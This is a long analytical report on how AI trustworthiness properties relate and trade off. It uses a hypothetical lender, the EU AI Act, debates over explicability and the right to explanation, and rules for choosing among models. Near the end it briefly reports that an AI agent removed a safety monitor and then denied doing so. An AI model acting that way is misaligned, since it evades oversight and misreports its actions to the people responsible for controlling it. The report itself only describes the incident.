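$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_0(1-p_0)}{n_0}+\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n_1}} \approx 0.042$$

or about 4 points either way. The true gap could be 7 points, so the lender has not yet shown that it is below 5. It needs a larger sample. Nobody could do this calculation for a requirement that combined fairness with four other properties without first deciding how to add them up.

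The Act mostly leaves the choice of metric to the provider. According to StandICT.eu's *prEN 18228 AI Risk Management*, the draft standard on risk requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk. Article 15 requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and methods for measuring accuracy and robustness, but Articles 10, 13 and 14 contain no similar provision. The argument from testing is therefore stronger for robustness than for fairness or human oversight.

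Separate duties can also go to different parties. Article 14 distinguishes between oversight measures that the provider builds into the system and those that the provider identifies for the deployer to carry out. If the lender buys its model, the software firm can build the stop button, but only the lender can train its staff to use it and give them the authority to do so. If nobody stops a faulty model, an investigator can ask whether the button failed, which would suggest a fault by the software firm, or whether staff were afraid to press it, which would suggest a fault by the lender.

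The work also requires different kinds of expertise. Someone who can find discrimination in loan records may know nothing about how attackers poison training data, and neither skill helps much in designing a screen that keeps a tired loan officer alert. The European committee drafting the AI standards has separate working groups for cybersecurity, engineering and societal aspects.

EU law allows a provider to meet part of an article of the AI Act by complying with another law. Under Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act (2024), which governs the security of digital products, a high-risk AI system that satisfies that law's conditions counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 of the AI Act. It must still meet the accuracy and robustness requirements of the same article. The Omnibus goes further for AI in certain regulated products by letting the Commission limit individual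 requirements of the AI Act where product law already gives equivalent protection, provided that the overall level of protection does not fall. Such substitutions would be hard to make if the AI Act had merged the requirements.

### Why a surplus cannot pay for a failure

Minimum standards stop a lender from making up for poor fairness with excellent robustness. Article 16 of the AI Act makes this rule legally binding by requiring the provider to comply with all of the requirements. A provider with an excellent result under Article 15 must therefore still examine its data under Article 10.

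Article 9 contains a stricter version, which applies to hazards rather than properties. The provider must judge the remaining risk from each hazard to be acceptable, and also the overall remaining risk. If $r_i$ is the remaining risk from hazard $i$, $R$ is the overall risk, and $t_i$ and $T$ are the highest acceptable levels, a system passes only if

$$r_i \le t_i \ \text{ for every } i, \quad \text{and} \quad R \le T$$

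The Act does not supply the numbers. Suppose the lender counts creditworthy people whom its model wrongly refuses, and accepts at most 40 per 1,000 from any one cause and at most 100 in total. It compares two candidate models:

| Wrongful refusals per 1,000 creditworthy applicants | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Because of biased loan records | 60 | 38 |
| Because of a recession | 5 | 38 |
| Because of errors in applicants' files | 5 | 20 |
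| Total | 70 | 96 |
| Result | Fails | Passes |

The rule rejects model C, although it turns away 26 fewer creditworthy people per 1,000 than model D, and a critic could fairly call that perverse. The defense of the rule depends on who bears the harm. If the 60 people are nearly all from group 1, their group bears most of the harm from model C, and they gain little from its accuracy in a recession. The law also treats discrimination as a wrong in itself, even if fewer creditworthy people are turned away overall. If every cause of error affected all applicants at random, this defense would be much weaker, and the lender would have a good reason to prefer model C.

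The Act also limits the ban on compensation. Article 15 requires only an "appropriate" level of robustness, and under Article 9, providers must seek "an appropriate balance" when they implement the requirements. So the lender may accept a slightly less accurate model to reduce bias, as long as its accuracy remains appropriate.

Article 14 comes closest to letting one property compensate for another. It directs human oversight particularly at risks that persist after the provider has applied the other requirements, so a careful reviewer can catch some of the errors that the model still makes. This oversight adds to the other duties, so a lender must still examine its data even if an officer reviews every refusal.

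### When every test passes and the system fails

The main objection to treating each property as a separate requirement is that a system can pass every test and still fail because its parts interfere with each other. Suppose the lender's fairness team now tests the model on a large enough sample of this year's applications and finds a gap of 3 points, within the limit of 5. The robustness team then tests the model on data from the last recession. Accuracy falls by 4 points, also within a limit of 5, and both teams approve the release.

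But the 4-point drop is an average over two groups of equal size. Accuracy fell by 1 point for group 0 and 7 points for group 1. No one has seen the problem, because the fairness team never looked at recession data and the robustness team never compared the groups.

Defenders of separation can reply that the lender needs a joint test, which it can run without merging the requirements. It can keep its fairness limit and check it on recession data as well as on this year's. With a merged score, the gap could go unnoticed again. This reply seems right, but joint testing takes more work. Five properties make ten pairs, and the lender would have to test many of them under several conditions. It would also have to make someone responsible for the joint tests, because neither team has a reason to run them unasked.

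The AI Act gives that job to the provider. Article 9 requires it to consider the "effects and possible interaction" of the requirements when it chooses measures against risk. Other links appear throughout the articles:

| Provision | Linked to | How they connect |
|---|---|---|
| Article 13, information | Article 15, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | The instructions must state the levels the provider tested and what could change them |
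| Article 13, information | Article 14, human oversight | The instructions must describe the oversight measures, including tools for interpreting output |
| Article 14, human oversight | Article 13, information | Overseers must understand the system's limits and interpret its output correctly |
| Article 15, robustness | Article 10, data and bias | Both address feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs become its later inputs |

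Oversight depends on information, and this dependence has the clearest practical consequences. If the software firm's instructions don't mention that accuracy drops during recessions, a loan officer at the bank may have a working stop button but not know to press it during one. The firm's failure to disclose the drop then looks like a failure of oversight. Separate requirements help here because they let an authority trace the harm back to the firm.

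Feedback loops are harder to assign to one article. When the lender refuses good payers from group 1, it never records their repayments. A model that keeps training on the lender's records then has few examples of successful loans in that group and may refuse even more of its members. Article 10 covers this as bias in data, and Article 15 covers it as robustness. A lender with a separate team for each article would have to make sure that at least one team monitored these loops.

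The duty to consider interactions is also weaker than the duties it connects. Article 9 does not specify which combinations to test or how large an interaction is too large. Joint testing would reveal the 7-point drop for group 1 but would not show how to fix it. Whether the lender can fix it while keeping its other results within their limits depends on how much the techniques for improving one property damage another, which experiments have to measure.

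## The view that transparency and explainability serve the other properties

A third view treats transparency and explainability as means of securing other properties, such as fairness and robustness, although lists of AI principles usually put them all on the same level. For example, people want a lender to treat them fairly, and they want information about its model to help them find out whether it does.

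### Transparency as a "pro-ethical condition"

The phrase comes from Turilli and Floridi's *The ethics of information transparency* (2009). They use "transparency" to mean an organization's choice of which information to make accessible. They argue that transparency is not an ethical principle in itself because it can be ethically neutral. For example, an operating system that tells its user about new e-mail discloses information without raising any moral question.

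This argument is somewhat hasty, since fairness is also irrelevant to e-mail alerts but is still considered a principle. Turilli and Floridi's stronger point is that disclosure can either help or damage a principle. Some principles, such as accountability, safety and informed consent, depend on information. When Ford recalled 13 million Firestone tires in 2001, drivers' safety depended on knowing that the tires could burst. Other principles, such as privacy and copyright, limit who may see or use information, and transparency helps by telling people what the limits are. False, partial or excessive information can damage both kinds of principle. Turilli and Floridi give the example of Enron, whose accounts disclosed many figures that made the company harder to hold accountable.

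They conclude that an organization should also disclose how it produced its information. Suppose the lender publishes a gap of 3 percentage points between the groups' approval rates, but leaves out everyone who gave up halfway through the form, which asks for documents that few people in group 1 have. The figure is correct, but it misleads anyone who doesn't know how the lender calculated it.

This view may help explain why transparency is so popular. *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence in Marketing for Social Good* summarizes a review in which Jobin and colleagues found transparency in 73 of 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines, more than any other principle. Justice and fairness came second, with 68. The reviewers thought Turilli and Floridi's point might be part of the reason. This is plausible because organizations that disagree about ends can still agree on a means that serves many of them.

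NIST's diagram also sets transparency apart, but it shows validity and reliability as supporting the other characteristics too, so it doesn't divide the characteristics into means and ends.

### A fifth principle

Floridi and Cowls (2019) turned the idea into a framework in *A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society*, sorting 47 principles from six prominent documents under five headings. Four come from medical ethics: beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (avoiding harm), autonomy and justice. The fifth is explicability, which Floridi, Cowls and others had proposed a year earlier in *AI4People*. It combines intelligibility ("how does it work?") with accountability ("who is responsible for the way it works?").

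Floridi and Cowls argue that explicability enables their other four principles (beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy and justice). To tell whether a system does good or harm, people must understand what it is doing. To decide sensibly whether to delegate a decision to it, they must know how it would act in their place. To do justice after a serious failure, they must know whom to hold accountable, which requires understanding why the failure happened. Of the five properties in this report, fairness falls under justice, and much of controllability falls under autonomy, because Floridi and Cowls want people to be able to take back any decision they delegate. Robustness matters in their framework mainly as a way to avoid harm.

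The case for a separate principle rests on three claims, all of which critics have disputed. The first is that people need to understand AI systems to pursue the other principles. The second is that this need arises from AI in particular, because so few people can follow how it works. The third is that the other four principles do not already cover it.

### Accuracy without understanding

Medicine supplies good counterexamples to the first claim. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they still aren't certain why lithium stabilizes mood. They prescribed both drugs because they had evidence that they helped. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need!*, reviews an argument that some philosophers base on such cases. On this argument, doctors have a duty to prevent harm, so a hospital that prefers an explainable model to a more accurate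 opaque one exposes patients to missed diagnoses and unnecessary tests. *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* reports the harshest form of this charge, that putting interpretability first may be a "lethal prejudice".

The argument also applies to fairness. Buijsman cites Krishnan's point that auditors can find bias in the distribution of a model's outcomes, and developers can correct it, without interpreting the model.

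But accuracy on past records can mislead. In a well-known case, a neural network for predicting deaths from pneumonia learned that patients with asthma were at lower risk. In the records they were, because hospitals had sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the network to decide whom to admit might have sent these patients home. Further tests on the same kind of records would not have caught the mistake, because the pattern was real. To catch it, someone needed enough insight into the model to see that it associated asthma with lower risk, and also had to know that the asthma patients in the data had received special care. A defender of accuracy can rightly reply that the hospital should test the network on the decision it will support, but someone first has to notice that predicting deaths under past treatment is a different task from deciding whom to treat.

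Buijsman also argues that even if outcomes are what count, as the critics hold, the final decision matters more than the model's output, and in high-stakes settings a person usually uses that output to make the decision. He cites an experiment in which people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. Working alone, they were right 55.5% of the time. With advice from a system that was right 86% of the time, they were right 53.9% of the time, because they usually stuck to their first answer when the system disagreed. Buijsman expects good explanations to help, though he concedes that the common explanation methods have made little difference in most experiments. *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* adds that clinicians may prefer an interpretable system to a more accurate black box, and a model's accuracy doesn't help patients if doctors refuse to use it.

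Critics also complain that demanding explanations from AI sets a double standard. A loan officer who goes by instinct may be unable to say why she refused someone, and psychologists have found that people's accounts of their own decisions often don't match the causes. Defenders of explicability answer that an outsider can still explain much of what the officer does from her training, the bank's policy and the habits of her profession. This answer is only partial, because a policy that explains why officers in general refuse people with recent missed payments may not explain why this officer refused this applicant late on a Friday afternoon.

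### Decisions that need reasons

*A Misdirected Principle with a Catch* (Robbins, 2019) disputes the second claim. Robbins agrees that some decisions need an explanation but denies that this has anything to do with AI. For example, he asks his daughter to explain herself when she hits her brother, but he doesn't mind if she has no idea why she suddenly starts dancing, because dancing doesn't hurt anyone. He thinks it would be absurd to demand that children be "explicable" in general.

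Robbins would likewise let an opaque model flag suspicious card payments, because the customer can confirm that a payment is genuine. He would also let one listen to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. He reports that such a system recognized cardiac arrests with 93% accuracy, against 73% for human operators, and did so 30 seconds sooner on average. He reasons that at worst the system will miss a case that the operator would have missed anyway. In a footnote, he mentions a colleague's worry that operators may come to assume all is well unless the system raises an alarm, in which case the system could do harm.

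Supporters of explicability could limit their principle to decisions that significantly affect people, and *AI4People* does refer to "socially significant decisions". Robbins replies that the principle would then no longer be specific to AI, because a harmful decision needs reasons whether a person or a machine makes it. This seems right, but it only turns a principle for AI into a principle for decisions in general, and a refused loan needs an explanation under either one.

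His other argument, the "catch" of his title, is that explainable machine learning is pointless even for loans. An explanation helps only if somebody can tell whether the reasons in it are acceptable. A checker would throw out a refusal based on the applicant being short and living in a mostly dark-skinned neighborhood, but would accept an approval based on low debts and a high income relative to rent. But a lender that already knows which reasons are acceptable can write them into an ordinary program and doesn't need machine learning.

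The catch is weaker than it looks, because knowing which reasons are acceptable is different from knowing how much each should count. The lender may be sure that missed payments matter and height does not, but have no idea how many points to deduct for a payment missed four years ago by someone whose income has since doubled. A model can estimate that from ten years of loans, and a person can still check whether any of its reasons are unacceptable. Robbins has a point about the limits of such checking, since a wrong weight is much harder to spot than a forbidden reason.

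For the lender, his conclusion is stricter than the principle he rejects. Because a refusal needs an explanation, he would not let opaque machine learning make the decision at all. Buijsman looks for a way around this with an example from health insurance. The insurer automatically pays claims that an opaque model scores highly, and an employee decides the rest without AI, so a person can always explain a rejection.

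A lender could copy this design by approving high scorers automatically and sending everyone else to a loan officer. In the hypothetical example, the officer would decide on 30% of group 0 and 60% of group 1, knowing that all of these applicants had scored low. The design ensures that each refusal can be explained, but it makes group 1 depend more than group 0 on one person's judgment. The lender would have to check both the officer's and the model's decisions for bias.

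### Whether a means can be a principle

Other critics accept that people often need explanations but deny that this requires a fifth principle. They say that doctors must explain a diagnosis because patients have a right to decide about their own bodies, and that lenders must explain a refusal because justice requires a fair chance to appeal. They argue that the need for explicability always comes from another principle, so it is a requirement for applying principles rather than a principle itself.

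Defenders answer that a rule about how to serve the other principles can itself be a principle, even if it is not among the most general moral truths. The principles of medical ethics are useful because people with different moral theories can accept them as a middle layer between theory and practice, and such a rule can belong to that layer. One example is "mutuality", a proposed principle of medical ethics under which people look for ways to advance all their values together before they sacrifice any. *The Dual Nature of Explicability in AI Ethics* (Cheon, 2025) treats explicability as a prima facie duty, one that holds unless a weightier duty overrides it. For Cheon, the duty serves both to let people who receive decisions place warranted trust in those decisions and to enhance the autonomy of the people who make them.

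The lender would have to explain refusals whether or not explicability counts as a principle. Either way, if explicability matters only because it enables other things, it doesn't matter where it enables nothing. The more important disagreement is over whether anyone could have a claim to an explanation in such a case.

### A perfect model that gives no reasons

The lender's model could be perfectly fair and robust even if nobody could explain its decisions. In one version of this case, the model refuses 10% of good payers in each group, in both booms and recessions. It is fair and stable by that measure, but it still turns away 126 of the 1,260 good payers in the example. Some of them may have an error in their file that an explanation would reveal. They would benefit from the explanation because it would help make the decision accurate, so this version does not show whether explanations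 are also valuable in themselves.

In a stricter version, the model never makes a mistake, and everyone knows that the applicants it refuses would have defaulted. It is then harder to say what a refused applicant could complain about.

An applicant refused a mortgage without explanation could complain that she cannot plan. She doesn't know whether to pay off her credit card, wait a year or give up on buying a house. This complaint has nothing to do with how fair or robust the model is. So explanation is more than a means to the other properties on the list, because it also helps people run their own lives. It could still be only a means to planning, however. If the lender told her exactly what would change the result, such as eight months without a missed payment, but not why, she could plan without an explanation.

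If the applicant still has a complaint, it is that somebody holds power over her without having to answer to her. Buijsman discusses Lazar's argument that explanations are a condition of democratic legitimacy, and that good results are therefore not enough to justify using power. Intuitions differ here. The complaint seems weak against one small lender among fifty, because the applicant can go elsewhere, and much stronger against a credit bureau whose score every lender uses. Lotteries suggest that people can accept an outcome nobody can explain to them, though lottery players know the rules and choose to play.

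The thought experiment also depends heavily on the assumption that "everyone knows this". A real lender cannot know that its model makes no mistakes, because it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. Applicants know even less unless the lender publishes its test results. The example therefore removes explainability but still requires a great deal of transparency.

That fits a claim in *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations* (Mattioli, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) that explainability is neither enough to justify using a system nor necessary for it, because people can be justified in using a tool even if they cannot justify it by its inner workings. Evidence of its performance would justify using the perfect model. A real lender has less of that evidence and so needs explanations more.

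### The right to explanation

Vredenburgh argues in *The Right to Explanation* (2022) that people have a claim to explanations because they have a right to informed self-advocacy. According to Buijsman's summary, this includes being able to present one's interests to decision-makers, use one's knowledge of the rules to pursue one's goals, and hold decision-makers to account for mistakes or unfairness.

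The perfect model makes no mistakes to correct, so that last use of an explanation disappears, but the other uses remain. A list of changes that would reverse the refusal would help the applicant apply again, but it would not help her argue for a different rule. She may think eight months is too long for someone who missed payments because of an illness, but to argue that, she needs to know what the eight months are for.

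*Explanation and the Right to Explanation* objects that the moral reasons for wanting such explanations ask for something that is difficult, if not impossible, to extract from automated systems, and it recommends judging these systems by their outcomes. Buijsman also thinks current methods fall short, but concludes that organizations should arrange their decisions so that a person can explain them. He considers the alternative of publishing a system's goals, performance and known biases. This would let people challenge the system as a whole, but it would not help someone who thinks the system is acceptable but her own case went wrong.

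The EU's General Data Protection Regulation already gives people a right of this kind. It entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in significant decisions that a company makes purely by automated means. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on this right in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a 10-euro-a-month contract because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet, and the customer asked for this information.

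The court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company had actually applied to her data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. Telling her how far different personal data would have led to a different result could be enough. A company could therefore be very transparent, by disclosing its entire algorithm, without adequately explaining its decision.

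A company that believes the explanation would reveal a trade secret or someone else's personal data must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the applicant may see. The judgment does not allow a national law to exclude access as a general rule whenever a trade secret is at stake. The lender's fear of brokers gaming the score may therefore justify withholding some details, but the authority or court decides which ones.

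The court reasoned that people may contest an automated decision and express their point of view, and that they cannot do either effectively unless they understand the reasons for the decision. Applicants therefore have a firm legal right to an explanation, which the court justified as a means of exercising these other rights. The court was interpreting a regulation, so its ruling does not settle the philosophical question, but it does show that something can be compulsory without being an end in itself.

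### What a lender could drop

If explanation is only a means, a lender may do without it wherever something else serves as well. If it is an end, no substitute will do. The answer depends on what the explanation is for:

| Purpose of the explanation | Possible substitute | What the substitute leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Finding bias between groups | Error rates for each group | The cause of the gap |
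| Correcting a mistake in a file | A copy of the data that the lender used | Which entries affected the score |
| Planning a new application | A list of changes that would reverse the refusal | Why those changes matter |
| Challenging the lender's reasoning | None | |
| Getting an answer from those with power | None | |

Buijsman sees no good alternative to explanation in the fourth case, because someone can agree with the lender about all the facts and still dispute its conclusion. The fifth case counts only for people who think an explanation is valuable in itself.

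All the substitutes in the table are information that the lender discloses. A lender that stops explaining individual decisions therefore has to be more transparent in other ways, which is a good reason to treat transparency and explainability as separate requirements. The OECD and UNESCO put them under one heading, which makes it easy to miss that one can replace the other. A lender also cannot assume that explanations work better than the substitutes. For example, experiments are needed to show whether explanations expose bias.

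The distinction between means and ends also applies to robustness and controllability, though supporters of this view usually don't extend it that far. Robustness is valuable only if the behavior it preserves is good, and a stop button is valuable because it lets people prevent harm. By this standard, only fairness is clearly an end, and a framework that removed every means would list nothing else. A property should therefore not be removed just because it is a means. Before dropping explanations, a lender should have to show, for each kind of decision, that it has put something in place that works as well. That is easy for a card-fraud alert, which the customer can clear up with a phone call. It is much harder for a refused loan, because the applicant cannot dispute the lender's reasoning without knowing what it was.

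## The view that the properties compete and must be weighed

On a fourth view, conflicts between the properties are a normal part of building AI systems, and a list of principles is of little help without a way to settle them. For example, a lender that explains its refusals has to decide how much detail to give, because details that help applicants plan also help brokers cheat.

### The comparison with medical ethics

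*The Role and Limits of Principles in AI Ethics* (Whittlestone, Nyrup and colleagues, 2019) draws on decades of experience in medical ethics, where even the strongest advocates of the field's four principles accept that principles alone are not enough. People also have to work out what each principle means in a specific case and how to balance two that conflict.

AI principles are ambiguous and very general. People who agree that a lender should be fair may disagree about whether that means equal approval rates or equal error rates. Nearly everyone can support AI "for the benefit of humanity" because the phrase commits them to almost nothing. A pledge not to build autonomous weapons does commit its signatories, but it covers only one sector and has many opponents.

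The most serious weakness of AI principles is that they conflict in practice. A UK House of Lords committee declared it unacceptable to deploy any AI system that substantially affects someone's life unless the system could fully explain its decisions. Whittlestone and colleagues object that some diagnostic systems are more accurate than doctors but may be unable to meet this standard, and that everyone who uses such a system might still think it worth having. They worry that principles look like the result of a debate when "in reality they are simply postponing it".

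An organization can state a conflict openly without accepting it. Whittlestone and colleagues distinguish strict trade-offs from tensions that exist only because of present technology or social arrangements. If a tension may be temporary, an organization can wait and fund research instead, though this delays the benefits. Determining which conflicts among the five properties are temporary requires evidence.

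The comparison with medicine has limits. Sanderson, Schleiger and colleagues (2024) point out in *Resolving Ethics Trade-offs in Implementing Responsible AI* that AI developers lack the common goals, long professional history and professional accountability that doctors have. A doctor who balances principles badly may have to answer to a professional body, while a lender's engineers usually answer only to the lender. AI developers therefore have a greater need than doctors for explicit rules on balancing principles, but they are under less pressure to follow them.

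### Which properties conflict

The catalogue of ten interactions that Sanderson and colleagues published in 2023 offers some evidence of how often conflicts arise. They sort interactions into positive, negative and context-dependent ones. Seven of the ten involve accuracy or privacy, which are not among the five properties. Four entries connect two of the five, including one that also covers privacy:

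| Properties | How they can support each other | How they can conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness and robustness | Making a text classifier resist swapped words can make it fairer | Adversarial training can widen gaps between groups; a developer may keep a system reliable by excluding groups with too little data |
| Fairness and transparency | Disclosure can expose unfairness and create pressure to correct it | People can use what they learn about a system to gain an unfair advantage |
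| Transparency and explainability | The records that developers need for explanations can also supply material for disclosure | None listed |
| Transparency and robustness | Secrecy may protect a system less than it seems to | Details of a system's design and training data help attackers |

Only the interaction between transparency and explainability is plainly positive. The effect of robustness on fairness depends on the kind of robustness, and the effect of transparency on fairness depends on who uses the information. Sanderson and colleagues say that transparency may threaten robustness, but they note the opposing view and suggest disclosing more to parties who have earned more trust.

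This modestly supports the idea that the properties compete. The catalogue covers four of the ten possible pairs. It has no entry for controllability, or for explainability paired with fairness or robustness, partly because its authors chose aspects on which they could find literature. In each of the four pairs, one property can increase without reducing the other. The clearest trade-off in the catalogue is between fairness and accuracy, since the studies it cites found that fairness measures never improved accuracy and typically reduced it. The lender therefore has reason to look for conflicts, but not to assume it will always find one.

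### Five ways to settle a conflict

In their 2024 follow-up, Sanderson and colleagues compare five approaches for a team that does find a conflict.

The crudest way to resolve a conflict between the properties is to prioritize one, often because it is the easiest to achieve or because a regulator demands it. This takes little effort, but the team never examines how much of the other properties it is giving up.

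A second approach starts from a failure the team wants to prevent. For example, a bank worried about impersonators might ask customers for images of their faces. This intrudes on their privacy, so the bank adds security measures to protect the images. This approach bases priorities on a real risk, but the team may misjudge it, and the safeguards may not make up for the intrusion.

The third approach, from software engineering, is to map the design options and their effects before building anything. In the paper's example, a bank is choosing how its login system will recognize customers. A deep neural network would increase accuracy by 5% compared with an older statistical model but be harder to explain. Using faces as well as voices would increase accuracy by 10% but reduce privacy. The map lets the team see these conflicts while the design is still easy to change, although it becomes hard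 to read as the options multiply.

A team can also rank the candidate systems by a weighted sum of their scores.

The last approach comes from medical ethics and sets six conditions for overriding a principle. Suppose the lender wants its refusal letters to omit the exact points for each entry in an applicant's file, so that brokers cannot exploit them. It would need a stronger reason to protect the score than to explain it fully, and a realistic chance that omitting the points would stop the brokers. There must be no morally preferable alternative, such as checking rent receipts with landlords. The lender must also withhold as little as it can, minimize the harm to honest applicants and treat everyone affected impartially. The plan would probably fail the second condition if brokers could work out the points by sending in test applications.

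Teams can still disagree under these conditions, because one may justify a choice by the total benefit and another by the benefit to the worst-off people. Sanderson and colleagues conclude that no single approach suits every organization. They recommend looking for conflicts at the start, setting priorities or weights to suit the context, and recording the reasons for each decision.

### Four rules applied to three models

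None of this tells the lender which model to launch. For that, it needs a rule of choice, and reasonable rules can give different answers. Suppose it has three new candidates, unrelated to the earlier models with the same letters:

| | Fairness | Robustness | Explainability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Model B | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Model C | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.60 |

The fairness score depends on the gap between the groups' approval rates among people who would repay. It is 1 when there is no gap and falls to 0 when the gap reaches 20 percentage points. The gap is 1 point for Model A, 4 for B and 6 for C. The robustness score depends on how much accuracy a model loses in a recession. It is 1 when there is no loss and falls to 0 when the loss reaches 10 points. A loses 4 points, B loses 2 and C loses half a point. Explainability is the share of sampled refusals for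 which the stated reasons match the factors that affected the applicant's score.

All three models are on the Pareto frontier, the set of options that cannot be improved on one property without loss on another. Switching from A to B, for example, improves robustness but reduces fairness and explainability. Choosing among the three therefore requires a judgment about values. The lender could reject a fourth model that scored 0.75, 0.75 and 0.70 without such a judgment, because B is better on all three properties.

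In a **weighted sum**, the lender multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results. With equal weights, A scores 0.82, B scores 0.78 and C scores 0.75, so the lender chooses A. A's high fairness and explainability make up for its poor robustness.

The lender sets a minimum score of 0.70 for each property and rejects any model that scores lower on any of them. Model A fails on robustness and model C on explainability, so only model B is left.

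Under **strict priority**, the lender ranks the properties and compares the models on the first, using the second only to break a tie. It chooses C if robustness comes first and A if either of the other properties does. Exact ties are rare, so the lower-ranked properties rarely affect the choice. If robustness comes first, a model with a robustness score of 0.96 would beat C even if its fairness score were zero.

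The lender could soften this rule by treating small differences as ties, but then it might have no best model to choose, because each one loses to another. Suppose it ignores differences in robustness of up to 0.05 and breaks ties on fairness. Three other models score 0.90, 0.94 and 0.98 for robustness, and 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 for fairness. The first beats the second and the second beats the third, both on fairness, but the third beats the first on robustness.

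**Best weakest score.** The lender chooses the model whose lowest score is highest, taking NIST's remark about the weakest characteristic literally. The lowest scores are 0.60 for A, 0.75 for B and 0.60 for C, so it chooses B. This rule protects the weakest property, but it may not help the worst-off people, because a model could have three respectable scores and still do most of its harm to one small group.

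A single trustworthiness score is usually a weighted sum. If the lender published only model A's score of 0.82, nobody could tell that the model performs poorly in a recession.

A lender that uses only weighted sums may also be unable to choose a balanced model, whatever weights it sets. If B's robustness score were 0.77 instead of 0.80, B would still be on the Pareto frontier, and a lender that set minimum levels or picked the model with the highest weakest score would still choose it. But no set of weights would lead the lender to choose B. The average of A's and C's scores would be at least as good as B's on every property, so either A or C would always have a higher weighted sum.

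### An ordering in current use

A company can also set an order of priority before conflicts arise, as OpenAI does in its Model Spec, a public document describing how it wants its models to behave. The first draft, announced in *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024), separated broad objectives from rules and default behaviors. It gave the example of a request for phishing e-mails, which could help a security company train its filters or help a scammer.

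On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec under five values: a model should be faithful to what people intend, minimize harm, be honest and transparent, support people's agency and act with care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment when their instructions do not cover a situation. These values match the five properties only loosely. Neither fairness nor robustness has a heading, and "transparency" means that a model is truthful about what it knows, what it does and what it is unsure of.

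OpenAI calls faithfulness "the foundation" of its approach, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), but it settles conflicts mainly by levels of authority rather than by ranking values. *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, lists five levels. No instruction in a conversation can override a principle at the top level, Root. Only OpenAI sets System-level principles. Developers can change Developer-level principles, and users can switch off User-level principles by asking explicitly. Guideline-level principles give way whenever the context makes it clear that they should.

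The revision added a Root principle on controllability, which requires OpenAI's models to cooperate when authorized people monitor, correct, replace or stop them, even if the model is confident that those people are wrong. A user therefore cannot trade away human oversight for faster work. In practice this is more like a minimum requirement than a strict priority. As long as the model cooperates with oversight, it can be as helpful as the other principles allow, and it doesn't have to seek as much oversight as possible first.

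Levels of authority cannot settle every conflict. In one of the Spec's examples, a user who once asked the model to stop them from ordering sweets on impulse now asks it to order a lava cake. Both requests came from the same person, so neither has more authority. The Spec treats it as a mistake to place the order without comment, which ignores the earlier request, or to refuse flatly, which gives that request too much weight. The model should ask whether the user means to make an exception.

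Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that the five values are often in conflict and that the Spec is necessarily about trade-offs. He complains that in many of the new examples, several considerations already support the same answer, so the examples do not show what to do in hard cases. A written order also does not guarantee that models will follow it, and OpenAI admits that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that a week before the revision, the company disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so.

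### Properties without a common scale

One objection to weighing is that fairness, robustness and explainability may have no common unit. Whittlestone and colleagues themselves warn that values are "vague and unquantifiable" and that numbers often hide complex value judgments.

Suppose a second engineer thinks it is far too lenient to give a robustness score of 0 only when a model loses at least 10 points of accuracy in a recession, and lowers the threshold to 5 points. The three models' robustness scores become 0.20, 0.60 and 0.90. With equal weights, A now averages 0.68, B 0.72 and C 0.73, which reverses the ranking. Only the scale has changed, and many readers of the final score would never see it.

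One reply is that some rules do not need a common scale. Strict priority only requires the lender to rank the models on one property at a time. The lender can also set minimum levels in each property's own units, such as "no more than 3 points of accuracy lost in a recession", and B is still the only model to pass whichever engineer does the scoring. Choosing the model with the best weakest score does need a common scale, because it means comparing robustness scores with explainability scores. On the second engineer's scale, B and C tie at 0.60.

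The lender can also compare consequences instead of scores. Unfairness and poor robustness both lead it to refuse people who would have repaid, so it can count those people and see which groups they belong to. Explainability is harder to compare this way because nobody has measured how many wrongful refusals a clear letter is worth, though the lender assumes an answer whenever it chooses between A and C. The objection is therefore strong against presenting the choice as arithmetic, but weaker against weighing the properties at all, since the lender has to choose somehow.

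### Who sets the weights

Another objection is that weights can disguise a political choice as a technical one. Let $w$ be the weight on robustness, and let fairness and explainability share the rest equally. The three totals are then:

$$S_A = 0.925 - 0.325w, \qquad S_B = 0.775 + 0.025w, \qquad S_C = 0.65 + 0.30w$$

The lender chooses A if $w$ is below about 43%, C if it is above about 45%, and B in between. An engineer who raises the weight from a third to a half replaces the fairest model with the least fair one. Applicants in group 1 might care strongly about this change, but they would see only the final score.

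Defenders of weighing can answer that a team makes such choices whether or not it writes them down. Sanderson and colleagues observe that where an organization has no policy, the outcome can depend on the preferences and biases of individual team members. Publishing the weights would let applicants dispute them, which they cannot do with unrecorded preferences. The lender could also publish the weights at which its choice would change, so that readers could see whether a shift of a few percentage points would alter it.

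Minimum levels need to be set just as openly, because whoever sets them can decide the outcome in advance. All three models pass at a minimum of 0.60, and none passes at 0.80.

But publishing how the properties are weighed does not give anyone the power to change the weighting. Whittlestone and colleagues call for extensive public engagement so that a wide range of people can have a say in trade-offs. OpenAI has asked the public where they disagree with the balance in the revised Spec, but it still writes the document and sets its boundaries. Such consultation answers the objection that the choice is hidden, but not the objection that the wrong people are making it. In lending, a legislature can partly address the second objection by setting limits on unequal treatment that a lender may not weigh against its other aims.

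### Rights that are not open to balancing

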